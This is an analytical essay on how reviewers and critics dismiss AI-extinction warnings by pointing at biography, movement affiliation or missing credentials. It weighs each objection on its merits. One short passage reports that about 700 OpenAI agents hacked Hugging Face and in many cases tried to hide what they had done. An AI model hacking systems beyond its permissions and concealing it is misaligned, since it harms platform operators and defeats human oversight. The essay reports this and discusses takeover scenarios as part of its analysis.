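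"Aficionado" means a keen amateur, which is a strange word for two people who have run a research institute for years. Someone who read only the summary line would think Ball was dismissing them as hobbyists. But magazine editors usually write such lines, and Ball himself opens with a case for listening to them. He writes that most people who scream that the sky is falling can safely be ignored, but that Yudkowsky "is not most people". Yudkowsky was among the first to take superintelligent AI seriously, and Ball cites the same Altman and DeepMind connections as Roose.

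### The reviews with the biography removed

Each of these reviewers mixes objections to the argument with remarks about the person. One way to test how much the verdict depends on those remarks is to remove them and see whether the verdict still follows.

Most of Ball's objections don't depend on the authors' life stories. He introduces the fan fiction with "yes, really", and names two people it inspired who later became notorious, one of them an executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business, but his case would be just as strong without these details. His main objection is that the authors explain how current AI works and how a much more advanced one could kill everyone, but not how developers would get from one to the other or why every safeguard would fail. He also thinks that their plan for enforcing a ban, in which states would attack any country that defied it, could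 start a nuclear war, and that they make huge recommendations on subjects where they admit they are not experts. This last complaint does concern qualifications, but it is fair because it compares what the authors know with what they propose. It would apply equally to a computer science professor who wrote about deterrence.

An objection of this kind can also gain or lose force as events unfold, whereas nothing that happens to AI could bear on "yes, really". Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently without lasting harm, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. This failure bears on Ball's question, though it doesn't prove that safeguards must always fail.

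Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic ran under the rude headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", which implies that the authors unknowingly serve someone else's cause. In the passages that Book Marks reproduces, though, Becker attacks the book. He calls it "tendentious and rambling" and says that the authors "are just wrong" because they offer flat assertions and shaky analogies instead of an evidence-based scientific case. Readers can check that criticism against the book, and it doesn't depend on who the authors are. About a month earlier, The Atlantic had published Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), whose summary described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder to dismiss", so the headline didn't represent a settled view at the magazine.

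Becker was freer in conversation. He discussed the book on video with his friend Dave Karpf, who wrote up the highlights in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Becker imagined a better world in which Yudkowsky had become a middling science fiction writer, and compared the book's manner to that of a precocious teenager who never outgrew his worst habits. Karpf replied that Yudkowsky would still have started a cult, like L. Ron Hubbard, the science fiction writer who founded Scientology. More seriously, Karpf says that the authors never properly define intelligence, on which everything later in the book depends. If he is right, their argument has a gap near the beginning, and this criticism doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky was like at 15.

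In The New York Times, Stephen Marche had already written that the book "reads like a Scientology manual", with unhelpful parables and extra notes behind QR codes. He reviewed it together with two others, under the title "A.I. Bots or Us: Who Will End Humanity First?", according to Simanaitis (2025) in *A.I. Primers*. He compared following its tangents to being locked in a room with the most annoying students from college while they tried mushrooms for the first time. The excerpts on Book Marks describe what the book is like to read, which is a proper subject for a reviewer, but they don't dispute its premises or its central claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated the Scientology comparison when he summed up the book's reception in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*. He contrasted Max Tegmark's praise ("the most important book of the decade") with the Times review, which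 he described only as having "likened it to Scientology".

Gareth Watkins's New Statesman review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025), is the one piece whose argument depends on Yudkowsky's life story. Watkins writes that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and that treating him as one harms everybody, and he draws nearly all his evidence from Yudkowsky's life. He describes a boy determined to let readers know how clever he was, a burnout at 11 that ended his ordinary schooling (Roose says he left after eighth grade because of chronic illness), 122 chapters of Harry Potter fan fiction, and admirers whom Watkins considers the worst people in the world. The review centres on the death of Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda in 2004, at 19. Watkins quotes the eulogy, finds it moving, and concludes that Yudkowsky has been writing "about and against death" all along. He says he "can't tell you" whether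 AI will kill everyone.

This is Horgan's question again, and Yudkowsky's answer to him applies here too. Watkins's own chronology also counts against the theory. In it, Yudkowsky was at first ecstatic about superhuman AI, then thought it dangerous but manageable, and only recently decided that nobody could make it safe. If a horror of death lies behind his opinions, it lay behind the hopeful ones too, since a friendly superintelligence was supposed to let people live forever. That motive might explain why he cares so much about the subject, but it can't explain why he moved from hope to despair.

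Watkins does raise one objection that doesn't depend on biography, a doubt that intelligence exists "as a discrete property". It resembles Karpf's point about definitions, but Watkins drops it after half a sentence. The piece also gets part of the record wrong, or at least leaves a false impression, when Watkins remarks that this time there is no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres. The TIME essay had not proposed them either.

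Some hostile reviews left out the authors' life stories. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, opens with the principle that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and complains that the book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises instead. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, sets the authors' personalities aside on principle. It grants that one could say a lot about Yudkowsky as a person, but argues that if the book claims everyone will die, "the only question that matters" is whether it is correct.

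The review in The Argument then examines the book's reasoning more carefully than any of the other reviews. The reviewer finds three premises that the book defends openly: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer thinks the first is right, is unsure of the second and considers the third unproven. In the reviewer's view, the book barely defends two further premises: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly without also giving it long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer concludes that the book "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states", but still thinks that no company should be trying to build superintelligence.

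Ball disliked the book, and The Argument's reviewer, who has debated Yudkowsky in person for years, agrees with about half of it, but both say it leaves out steps between today's AI and the machine that kills everyone. Since two people with such different feelings about an author found gaps in the same part of the argument, those feelings are unlikely to explain the gaps. The Argument's reviewer does bring in some biography, remarking that Yudkowsky and Soares are not parents and that a parent knows how easily a much more experienced mind sees through a five-year-old's plot to steal ice cream. But this personal detail introduces a better illustration, and the reviewer says the book's argument holds up without it.

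These reviewers wrote mostly about Yudkowsky's life and less about Soares's. Soares appears as the man who cut the text, as he joked to Roose when he said that Yudkowsky had written 300% of the book and he had written "another negative 200%". The Spectator's World edition gives him one sentence, which describes him as a slight, softly spoken man who looks like the Google engineer he used to be, and Yudkowsky as a "bear of a man" in a fedora. Soares's degree and years in software engineering would have undermined the picture of a book by self-taught eccentrics. If Yudkowsky's lack of schooling counts against the book's argument, Soares's computer science degree ought to count for it, and the argument is the same whichever of them wrote it.

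### Fan fiction and religion

Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction is an easy detail for a hurried reviewer to use because it sounds absurd when mentioned briefly, but it sounded less absurd when writers described its contents. The Spectator's September piece described Harry objecting to a spell that turns a person into a cat because it breaks the conservation of energy. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he writes fiction because nonfiction can explain a proof of Bayes's rule, but only a story can show what it feels like to reason with it. So the book was teaching material. Its popularity shows that he could hold an audience's attention, but it has no bearing on whether he understands AI.

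Some critics have misdescribed Yudkowsky's fiction. In Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, a passage from the writer Casey Mock likens the doomers' way of thinking to "erotic Harry Potter fan fiction" and adds that Yudkowsky has delivered some of his forecasts in that medium. Mock confuses two works. Roose and Watkins both list the Harry Potter story separately from a much longer one, set in the world of Dungeons & Dragons, which has sadomasochistic themes and contains Yudkowsky's ideas on decision theory. Mock is right that Yudkowsky has put serious views into erotic fiction. But Mock's underlying complaint, that the doomers' predictions have kept failing, is much better and doesn't depend on the fiction.

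Religious imagery is even more common. Besides the preacher, the prophets, the guru and Scientology, Galston's column relays a comparison between rationalist reading groups and Bible study. In it, the Catholic theologian Ilia Delio says that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that all of these apply. Her definition is broad enough to include secular institutions such as law schools. Ian Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a personal essay published a year after the book, has sections headed "The prophet" and "The gospel according to Harry Potter". Yudkowsky said no when Horgan asked whether he was religious in any way.

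Writers also use this language about people with degrees. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) profiled Nick Bostrom, then a professor at Oxford. In it, the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier says of the debate over dangerous AI that people think it is about technology, "but it is really about religion". Byron also begins with an arcane religion, and means the whole world of AI, including people who fall in love with chatbots. Forecasting the end of humanity seems to invite the comparison, whether or not the forecaster has a doctorate.

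As criticism, the religious comparison can mean that believers don't respond to evidence. That is worth investigating, and a reporter could do so by asking what would change their minds, as Roose did when he brought up interpretability. Usually, though, the comparison only adds atmosphere. Byron, for example, writes that LessWrong is known for fomenting Roko's Basilisk, the idea that a future AI might punish people who had failed to help create it, even after their deaths. Byron leaves out that a user posted the idea and Yudkowsky deleted it, which the Spectator's September piece mentions and which makes the story at least as much about a forum owner trying to stop a panic as about a guru spreading one.

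### The case for telling the life story

Biography is still a legitimate part of this coverage. A profile is about a person, and Roose would have written a poor one if he had left the person out, as Yudkowsky preferred. Yudkowsky and Soares are also making drastic demands. They want governments to ban a technology whose early forms hundreds of millions of people use, and to enforce the ban by military force if necessary. Gioino reports that Soares said on a podcast that he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if the Canadians had a real chance of building a superintelligence. Voters who hear a proposal like that are entitled to ask who is making it. Duncan argues similarly that the rationalists' history matters now that people from the movement want the public to trust them on AI.

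Most readers have not spent years on the subject, so they cannot do what The Argument's reviewer did and will at some point have to take somebody's word. For them, facts about the speaker are part of the evidence, as in the example of the expert who would have given the warning anyway.

Some facts about a thinker help readers much more than others. The reviewer for the magazine Arc points out that Yudkowsky and Soares think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, perhaps once humans have re-engineered themselves to be clever enough to build it, and that they play this down in their book to build a coalition. Someone who supports a ban because they never want superintelligence would want to know that. The reviewer rejects those hopes for humanity's future but still thinks it would be unwise to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky's change of mind about building AI is also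 useful to know, because it shows him abandoning a position in which he had invested his youth. Transformer's *Book Review* presents the change as a Greek tragedy, in which the hero sets out to build the machine, turns to warning about it, and finds that his warnings have intoxicated the people he meant to frighten. The reviewer broadly shares the alarm but calls the book a chore to read.

Biography can also answer a charge of bad faith. Rod Brooks, an MIT roboticist, told The Spectator that people like Yudkowsky and Altman resemble the charlatans who once went from town to town announcing the end and "pocketing money". Brooks also had technical objections, including that deploying robots takes far longer than people imagine, but this charge is about motive, so how the accused live is relevant. In October 2026 Gioino reported in Fortune that Soares had not paid into his retirement account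 for about ten years, because he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. This is decent evidence that he means what he says, since people who are only pretending to expect the apocalypse don't usually stop saving for old age. It doesn't answer Becker, who called the authors wrong, because a sincere person can still be wrong. Fortune's headline identified Soares as an "Ex–Google engineer", although he had left the company twelve years earlier.

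## Dismissal by affiliation with a movement or institute

Profiles and book reviews mostly judged Yudkowsky by his own life, but in the autumn of 2026 many critics judged warnings about AI by the movement or institute the speaker belonged to. These critics usually argue that members of the group believe in the danger for some reason other than the evidence, such as faith, money or a wish to fit in, so the public learns little about AI from their warnings. Some writers go further, often without admitting it, and treat the warnings as false.

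Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)*, an article for Imperial College London's student newspaper, that in September an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The caption gives no reason for disliking effective altruists and would mean nothing to anyone who didn't already know which side they are on.

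These sides had begun to form by 2023, when *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* described an "identity-based conflict" that the pause letter had exposed, between people most concerned about AI's existing harms and people most concerned about the future risks of powerful AI. In a debate like this, a writer can pass judgment on someone just by naming their side. Naming an institute can have the same effect. MIRI's name counted in favour of Doocy's unnamed expert, while the Future of Life Institute's name counted against Tegmark.

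### TESCREAL as an explanation

The philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, makes the fullest version of the argument. The acronym covers the four movements already described (transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) and three others. Extropians hope to hold off decay through technology, singularitarians look forward to humans merging with machines, and modern cosmists want the resulting beings to spread through the universe.

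Torres (2026) argues in *The Media Is Failing Us* that every reporter covering the race to superintelligence should be able to answer seven questions, ideally from memory, starting with what TESCREAL means and what an existential risk is. According to Torres, the AI companies grew out of a movement that wants superintelligence to bring about a posthuman civilisation, with trillions of digital people living in simulations run on planet-sized computers. Torres says the companies pursued this vision before they pursued profit. The companies warn that a superintelligence outside human control could kill everyone, but Torres thinks that one built to serve the movement's goals would almost certainly end the human species too. Torres complains that major outlets nevertheless "platform" members of the movement such as Bostrom, Kokotajlo, Coxon and Soares, and that many journalists know little about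 what the movement wants.

Torres was an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and knows it from the inside. Parts of the history are also well documented, such as Yudkowsky's role in the beginnings of DeepMind and OpenAI. Torres's claim that every major company in the AI race came directly out of the movement is too sweeping, because Google and Meta were already huge companies before they joined the race. The best part of Torres's case concerns values. A reader who hears that an expert wants AI to be safe will assume this means safe for people as they are now, and won't learn from the label "AI expert" if that expert hopes AI will eventually replace people with something better.

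None of this is a reason to think superintelligence is less dangerous. If Torres is right, humanity faces extinction whether or not the companies can control what they build, which is an even stronger reason not to build it than the one Soares gives. The acronym also puts Soares, who wants governments to stop the companies, in the same movement as the people who run them. Membership might explain why they all take superintelligence seriously, but not why some are building it while others want a ban. A reporter who knows only that a source is a "TESCREAList" therefore doesn't know what the source wants done.

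Other writers have adapted the idea. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, an article for the Catholic magazine Crisis, Sammons (2026) asks why Altman and Amodei work relentlessly on something they say could end the world, and answers "In a word, TESCREAL." He calls it a religion and an "ape of Catholicism", with technology as the saviour and entropy as the great enemy. He concedes that most of those given the label reject it as polemical, but says their statements and actions show that it fits, which readers can at least check for each person.

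Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, an essay for the Reactionary Politics Research Network, applies the label to whistleblowers who have left AI companies as well as to chief executives. Wallens begins by asking, sensibly, why the companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is imminent, and how exactly the machines would kill everyone. The essay then turns to the ideology behind the warnings, which Wallens traces to Anglo-American eugenics. The question about shutting down is a good one for Altman or Amodei, but it doesn't count against Soares, who wants governments to make the companies shut down their systems. Wallens also allows that whistleblowers' motives may vary from person to person, which matters to a journalist interviewing a particular whistleblower.

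### Fronts for the industry

Other critics suspect the companies' commercial motives. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) complains that talk of apocalypse or redemption makes people ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* is milder, granting that the doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith but arguing that people with other intentions are exploiting them.

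Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published in October 2026, was written by the site's founder, Josh Marshall. He starts by pointing out the oddity that the AI industry tells the public both that AI is essential and inevitable and that it has a significant chance of exterminating everyone, perhaps in as little as two or three years. Marshall observes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are "simultaneously ubiquitous" among the people developing AI and the people sounding the alarm. He calls these groups the "REL nexus" because he doesn't know a better name.

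Marshall's term is fairer than TESCREAL because it covers only groups whose names many members use for themselves. His observation about the overlap is also correct, and reporters should know about it when judging whether two sources are independent. The word "scare" in the headline is less fair because it implies that the fear is exaggerated, and nobody can establish that by finding out who is behind it.

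Scott Alexander, the blogger who endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, responded on 15 October to the charge that AI safety is an industry plot. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) separates three motives that critics attribute to the companies: advertising how powerful their products are, drawing attention away from present harms, and seeking rules that would leave the market to a few large firms. Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that researchers outside the big companies are just as worried, citing Hinton, Bengio and a survey of mostly academic researchers, and that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also says such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" as a business plan.

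Alexander overstates Hinton's independence. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, just after saying that Hinton quit a job at Google in 2023. But Hinton left that job to warn the public, and others gave up more. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. People exaggerating the danger to raise the value of their shares would not behave like this.

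Alexander's strongest evidence is a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debate AI safety strategy. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented the worry to sell Anthropic's products. But a sincere belief can later become profitable, so the transcript doesn't rule out Big Technology's milder charge. It also supports Torres and Marshall, because it is strong evidence that the future head of Anthropic and MIRI's founder belonged to the same circle a decade before the public had heard of either man.

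Lennard's complaint about distraction could be right even if everyone who gives a warning is sincere, because newspapers have limited space. An editor who agreed with it should assign more reporters to data centres, but would have no new reason to think superintelligence is safe. The charge of being an industry front is especially weak against Yudkowsky and Soares, since they want to ban what the industry is trying to build.

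### An odd subculture

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* a couple of weeks after the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Yudkowsky about the book. Newport traces the idea to a group of overlapping subcultures that formed in the early 2000s around "hyper-rational thinking". One branch argued that even a very unlikely catastrophe can justify heavy spending if it would be bad enough. Its members spent years asking what would happen if a rogue AI existed, and after ChatGPT appeared, many of them began to assume that one would. Newport thinks this is why people like him keep meeting believers with an "evangelical conviction" that AI gods are about to arrive.

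Newport's account gets the order of events wrong for Yudkowsky, who had given up hope of a solution to alignment seven months before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT therefore can't have turned his "if" into a "when". Yudkowsky also puts the chance that AI will kill him at 99.5%, so he doesn't need an argument about unlikely catastrophes. Newport may still be right about other members, since he claims only that the shift happened to many of them.

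Newport has a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone's social circle. He says that anyone giving a talk on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* would first have to explain why cloning one was about to become possible, and that Yudkowsky skipped the equivalent step and went straight to why superintelligence would be bad. In the comments, a safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models accepted the analogy and extended it. The researcher argued that a talk about fences would make sense if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the dinosaur and disagreed only about how soon they would succeed, and if some founders of the field thought the animals might wipe out humanity. The researcher also asked Newport whether he thinks superintelligence is impossible or merely distant. This is the right question, because the talk would be pointless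 only if superintelligence were impossible.

Newport's view of the group may also have led him to misread Yudkowsky. When Klein brought up critics who think AI progress is stalling, Yudkowsky said he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off his lawn. Newport took this as a true believer telling newcomers to keep out. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky meant people who have never heard of any AI except language models and so assume that if language models stall, the whole field will. This reading is more plausible because it answers Klein's question.

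Some of Newport's evidence is out of date. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations. By October 2026, Alexander could point to an OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and previously open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the case through a long joke about drones. In the joke, the government has never seriously regulated drones and has sidelined its aviation engineers. The money instead goes to bloggers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. These "Drone Safety Researchers" live in the same group houses and go to the same parties as the drone company employees they are supposed to be checking. Meanwhile, ordinary drones keep falling on people's heads, which the researchers consider a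 trivial irritation. Greenwood says the United States is handling AI in almost exactly this way.

The comparison with dogs is unlikely to change minds, because people who think AI might become superintelligent will reject it and the rest already agreed with Greenwood. The point about the houses and parties is much stronger. The people who check an industry shouldn't depend on it for their friends, and it would be newsworthy if bank examiners shared a house with bankers. Greenwood also has a point about the experts in aviation-style safety work. AI policy could use them whether or not superintelligence is coming.

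This objection is to giving certain people a regulator's job, and it has little bearing on whether they are right about AI. An aircraft inspector who goes on holiday with airline executives has a conflict of interest, but may still be right that a wing is cracked. Friendship with the industry would also normally lead an inspector to play down the danger. Greenwood answers that the companies gain from the alarm because they want to form something like a regulatory cartel, with their friends as its overseers. That might explain the behaviour of someone who hopes to oversee such a cartel, but it would not explain why Soares wants to ban the cartel's product.

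### Alexander and Pinker

Alexander's argument with the psychologist Steven Pinker shows how hard it can be to judge people and their ideas separately. In September 2026, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published by the magazine Quillette, Pinker (2026) argued that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. By Alexander's account, Pinker apologised for any unintended offence, denied making personal attacks and put forward four arguments for Alexander to answer.

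In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied to Pinker's arguments before promising to "move on to directly impugning your honor". He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids challenging anyone to a duel.

Pinker first argued that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity that can be increased without limit, until it becomes omniscience. He holds that any real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and at some point pass humans, which is all he needs for his own argument. He added that psychologists have found a general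 factor of mental ability in rats and other animals, and that the AI models that are best at one skill also tend to be best at others.

Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will keep improving, but he doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. Even a machine much cleverer than any person might have to wait months for a laboratory result, and that would affect how quickly it could do anything terrible. Alexander's ties to rationalists have no bearing on the merits of either man's argument.

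He also quoted doubts about AI's progress that Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and called him stubborn. This part of the letter is about Pinker himself, but readers can check his statements against what happened, which they can't do with the charge of dishonour.

Pinker returned in November with a 52-minute essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). In it he calls Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire", notes that he is a psychiatrist, and says that he himself had "deloped", a duellist's term for deliberately firing into the air, by declining the debate. The essay opens by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander wrote with Kokotajlo and others, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker then gives Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from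 one in five to one in three. He is obviously making fun of all this, but he also tells readers that 2027 was only the authors' single most likely year and that their median estimates were later.

Hollis Robbins (2026) judged the dispute in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Her Rand gave Pinker a point for calling such probabilities "moods with decimal points", which is rude but still criticizes a method. She also noted that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Alexander is therefore closer to Pinker than to Yudkowsky on a ban. Someone who knew only that Alexander was a rationalist and Pinker a critic of doomers would have expected them to disagree much more.

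### When agreement counts for less

The New Statesman's biographical argument against Yudkowsky fails for the same reason when applied to groups, since people can hold a true belief because their friends do. But shared membership does weaken the common argument that AI is worth worrying about because so many informed people are worried.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of some disaster at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Ten witnesses then warn of it, and each is twice as likely to do so if the danger is real as if it is not. If the warnings are independent, each one doubles the odds. Ten warnings multiply the odds by 1,024, which brings them to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. Independence means that once we know whether the danger is real, one person's warning makes another's no more or less likely.

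Now suppose that nine of the ten are repeating the first. They would have done so whether or not the warning was true, so their warnings don't change the odds. All ten together only double the odds, raising the reader's estimate from 1% to 2%. If the ten came from three separate circles, each with one original source, they would multiply the odds by eight and raise the estimate to about 7%.

Agreement among people who read the same blogs and live in the same houses is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. Effective altruist funding weakens it further, because a researcher whose salary depends on the danger has a reason not to decide that it is small. A story that quotes Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo as three experts who agree therefore gives readers less evidence than it appears to.

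They do not simply repeat one another either. nescio13 (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, a blog post that compares fear of AI with fear of climate change, remarks on the "wide diversity of views" within each group. Kokotajlo and Alexander wrote *AI 2027* together, yet Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour, while Alexander's estimates correspond to odds of between 4 to 1 and 2 to 1 against. Their odds thus differ by a factor of between 8 and 16. People who had copied their opinion from one source would not be that far apart. The right multiplier for ten members is between 2 and 1,024, and probably much closer to 2.

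The weight of people's agreement depends mostly on whether they checked the argument or only passed it on. Ten mathematicians who check a proof all rely on the same document, but their agreement is still strong evidence because each of them might have found a mistake. Hinton and Bengio may have met some of Yudkowsky's arguments before 2023, but they had spent their careers building the technology and were better placed than almost anyone to notice if the arguments were wrong about it. Their agreement with him should therefore count for more than that of someone who went into AI safety because of his Harry Potter story.

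Many people join a movement because they already agree with it, so it is not surprising that most effective altruists who work on AI safety are worried about AI. It would be more useful to know how many people examined the arguments carefully and then rejected them. Torres, who left the movement after ten years, should count as one of these people, at least regarding its hopes for the future.

In the example, the original witness's warning still doubles the odds, and the nine repetitions add nothing. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to make the case, and many in the movement got it from him. Belonging to a circle of believers is therefore a better reason to discount his followers than to discount him.

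### The critics' circle

The same test applies to the critics. Wallens, Sammons and Mathur published their accounts of TESCREAL within about two weeks in October 2026, and all three rely on Torres and Gebru. Wallens cites one paper by the two at least eleven times. The writers had mostly learned about the ideology from one source, but a reader who came across all three articles, and then Torres's own in November, might conclude that four writers had discovered it independently.

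The agreement is still some evidence, because a Catholic magazine and a network that studies reactionary politics don't often oppose the same people, and Sammons says he looked into what the accused have said and done. But Sammons found a false religion and Wallens found white supremacy, so each writer's own concerns may have influenced what they saw. Newport, who tells a similar history of the movement without using the acronym, is probably a more independent source.

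Critics of TESCREAL organise too. In September, Torres wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) that the publicity for Coxon's resignation appeared to be a "coordinated effort" by TESCREAL people. Less than four weeks later, Torres announced in *Humor and Dread* (2026) talks with about 15 academics and activists about founding an anti-TESCREAL institute, which might also publish Torres's book on the movement. People who want to change public opinion normally coordinate, and this is no more a reason to dismiss Coxon than to dismiss the 15 academics and activists.

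As with Yudkowsky, discounting those who repeat Torres's account does not discredit Torres's own testimony, which is worth hearing because Torres spent ten years inside the movement. As further evidence of expertise, Torres cites a 2023 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum that ranked Torres as the sixth most prolific contributor to the literature on existential risk.

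## Whether a degree in computer science is the right qualification

Torres offers a place in a forum's ranking as evidence of expertise, where most people would offer a degree. Readers who cannot follow the technical arguments about AI have to decide how much to trust either kind of evidence, often when two people with equally impressive introductions contradict each other. Socrates raises the same problem in one of Plato's dialogues, where he wonders whether anybody can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

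### What a novice can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who must choose between two self-described experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might still find:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
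2. the number of other experts who agree with each side;
3. other experts' opinions of the two people's competence, including the credentials they have awarded;
4. each expert's interests and biases;
5. each expert's track record, meaning how their earlier claims turned out.

Novices have difficulty judging experts' arguments, because only specialists can check most of the premises. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something by watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, though fluency is weak evidence because people can rehearse it. Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Interests can bias even fully qualified experts. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits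 reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement. A university passes students who have mastered the methods and accept the basic facts that its examiners consider fundamental. A novice can therefore infer from a computer science degree that some computer scientists were satisfied with the holder, but the degree is worth only as much as their own knowledge.

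Novices can sometimes check that knowledge themselves. An ordinary person in 2001 could not judge a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. People who keep getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, and Goldman thinks it is then reasonable to trust the people they train. If nobody has checked the teachers in a profession, its members can hold many credentials without knowing much. Goldman's example is the mental health profession, whose expertise the psychologist Robyn Dawes had questioned.

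*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, doubts that laypeople can reliably tell which expert to believe. That may be true in the hardest cases, but newspapers still have to decide whom to quote.

### The case for asking about a degree

A reporter with an hour to file a story can confirm a doctorate with one phone call. Goldman's other kinds of evidence all take longer to check, and requiring a degree also filters out a lot of cranks.

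Suppose 100 strangers write to a newspaper offering expert comment on AI, and ten of them know the subject. Nine of those ten have a relevant degree, and so do nine of the other 90. If an editor replies only to people with degrees, half of the 18 who get a reply will know the subject, compared with one in ten of the original 100. Only one of the 82 people the editor turns away will know the subject.

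Doctoral students usually have to learn, and be tested on, parts of the subject that don't interest them, and then defend a thesis to people who may think it is wrong. Someone self-taught chooses what to study and can go for years without noticing the gaps. This is a fair worry about Yudkowsky, and a degree would have partly answered it.

A computer science degree is useful as a filter mainly when an editor doesn't know a person's work. Once the editor knows that academic presses have published the work and that leading computer scientists think it worth arguing with, the editor learns little more from the lack of a degree.

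### Experts outside their fields

A degree certifies competence in one field, so it can mislead people when its holder speaks about another. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for people who are competent to judge questions in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work, Pauling accused them of fraud. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, by Ballantyne and Dunning, also counts untrained people who claim knowledge of a field as trespassers, so the charge can apply to Yudkowsky as well as to a Nobel laureate.

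According to Ballantyne, experts in a field have enough of its evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. He treats credentials as marks of social standing, which may or may not accompany this expertise. A self-taught person could therefore be an expert in his sense, but someone would still have to assess that person's evidence and skill.

Many questions belong to several fields at once, and Ballantyne calls them hybridized. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on what killed the dinosaurs, and none of their fields can settle it alone. How likely AI is to kill everyone is also a hybridized question. The answer depends on how capable the machines become, what they try to do, whether governments and companies could stop them, and whether they could get hold of anything that would kill eight billion people.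 Computer science covers the first of these, much of the second and little of the rest, so a computer science professor who gives a confident overall figure is also trespassing on other fields.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith objects that Ballantyne never explains who assigns intellectual territory to a particular group, and that he ignores the good outsiders can do. Both objections apply well to AI risk. Philosophers and self-taught writers were working on it when most computer scientists were not, so it would be strange to call them trespassers.

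Ballantyne sees two honest options for trespassers: acquiring the missing expertise, or keeping to the part of the question that their own field covers. They may also make conditional claims, such as "if the biologists are right about this, then that follows". He thinks three excuses for trespassing will usually fail: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that the trespassers' own evidence settles the question, and that their skills carry over to the other field.

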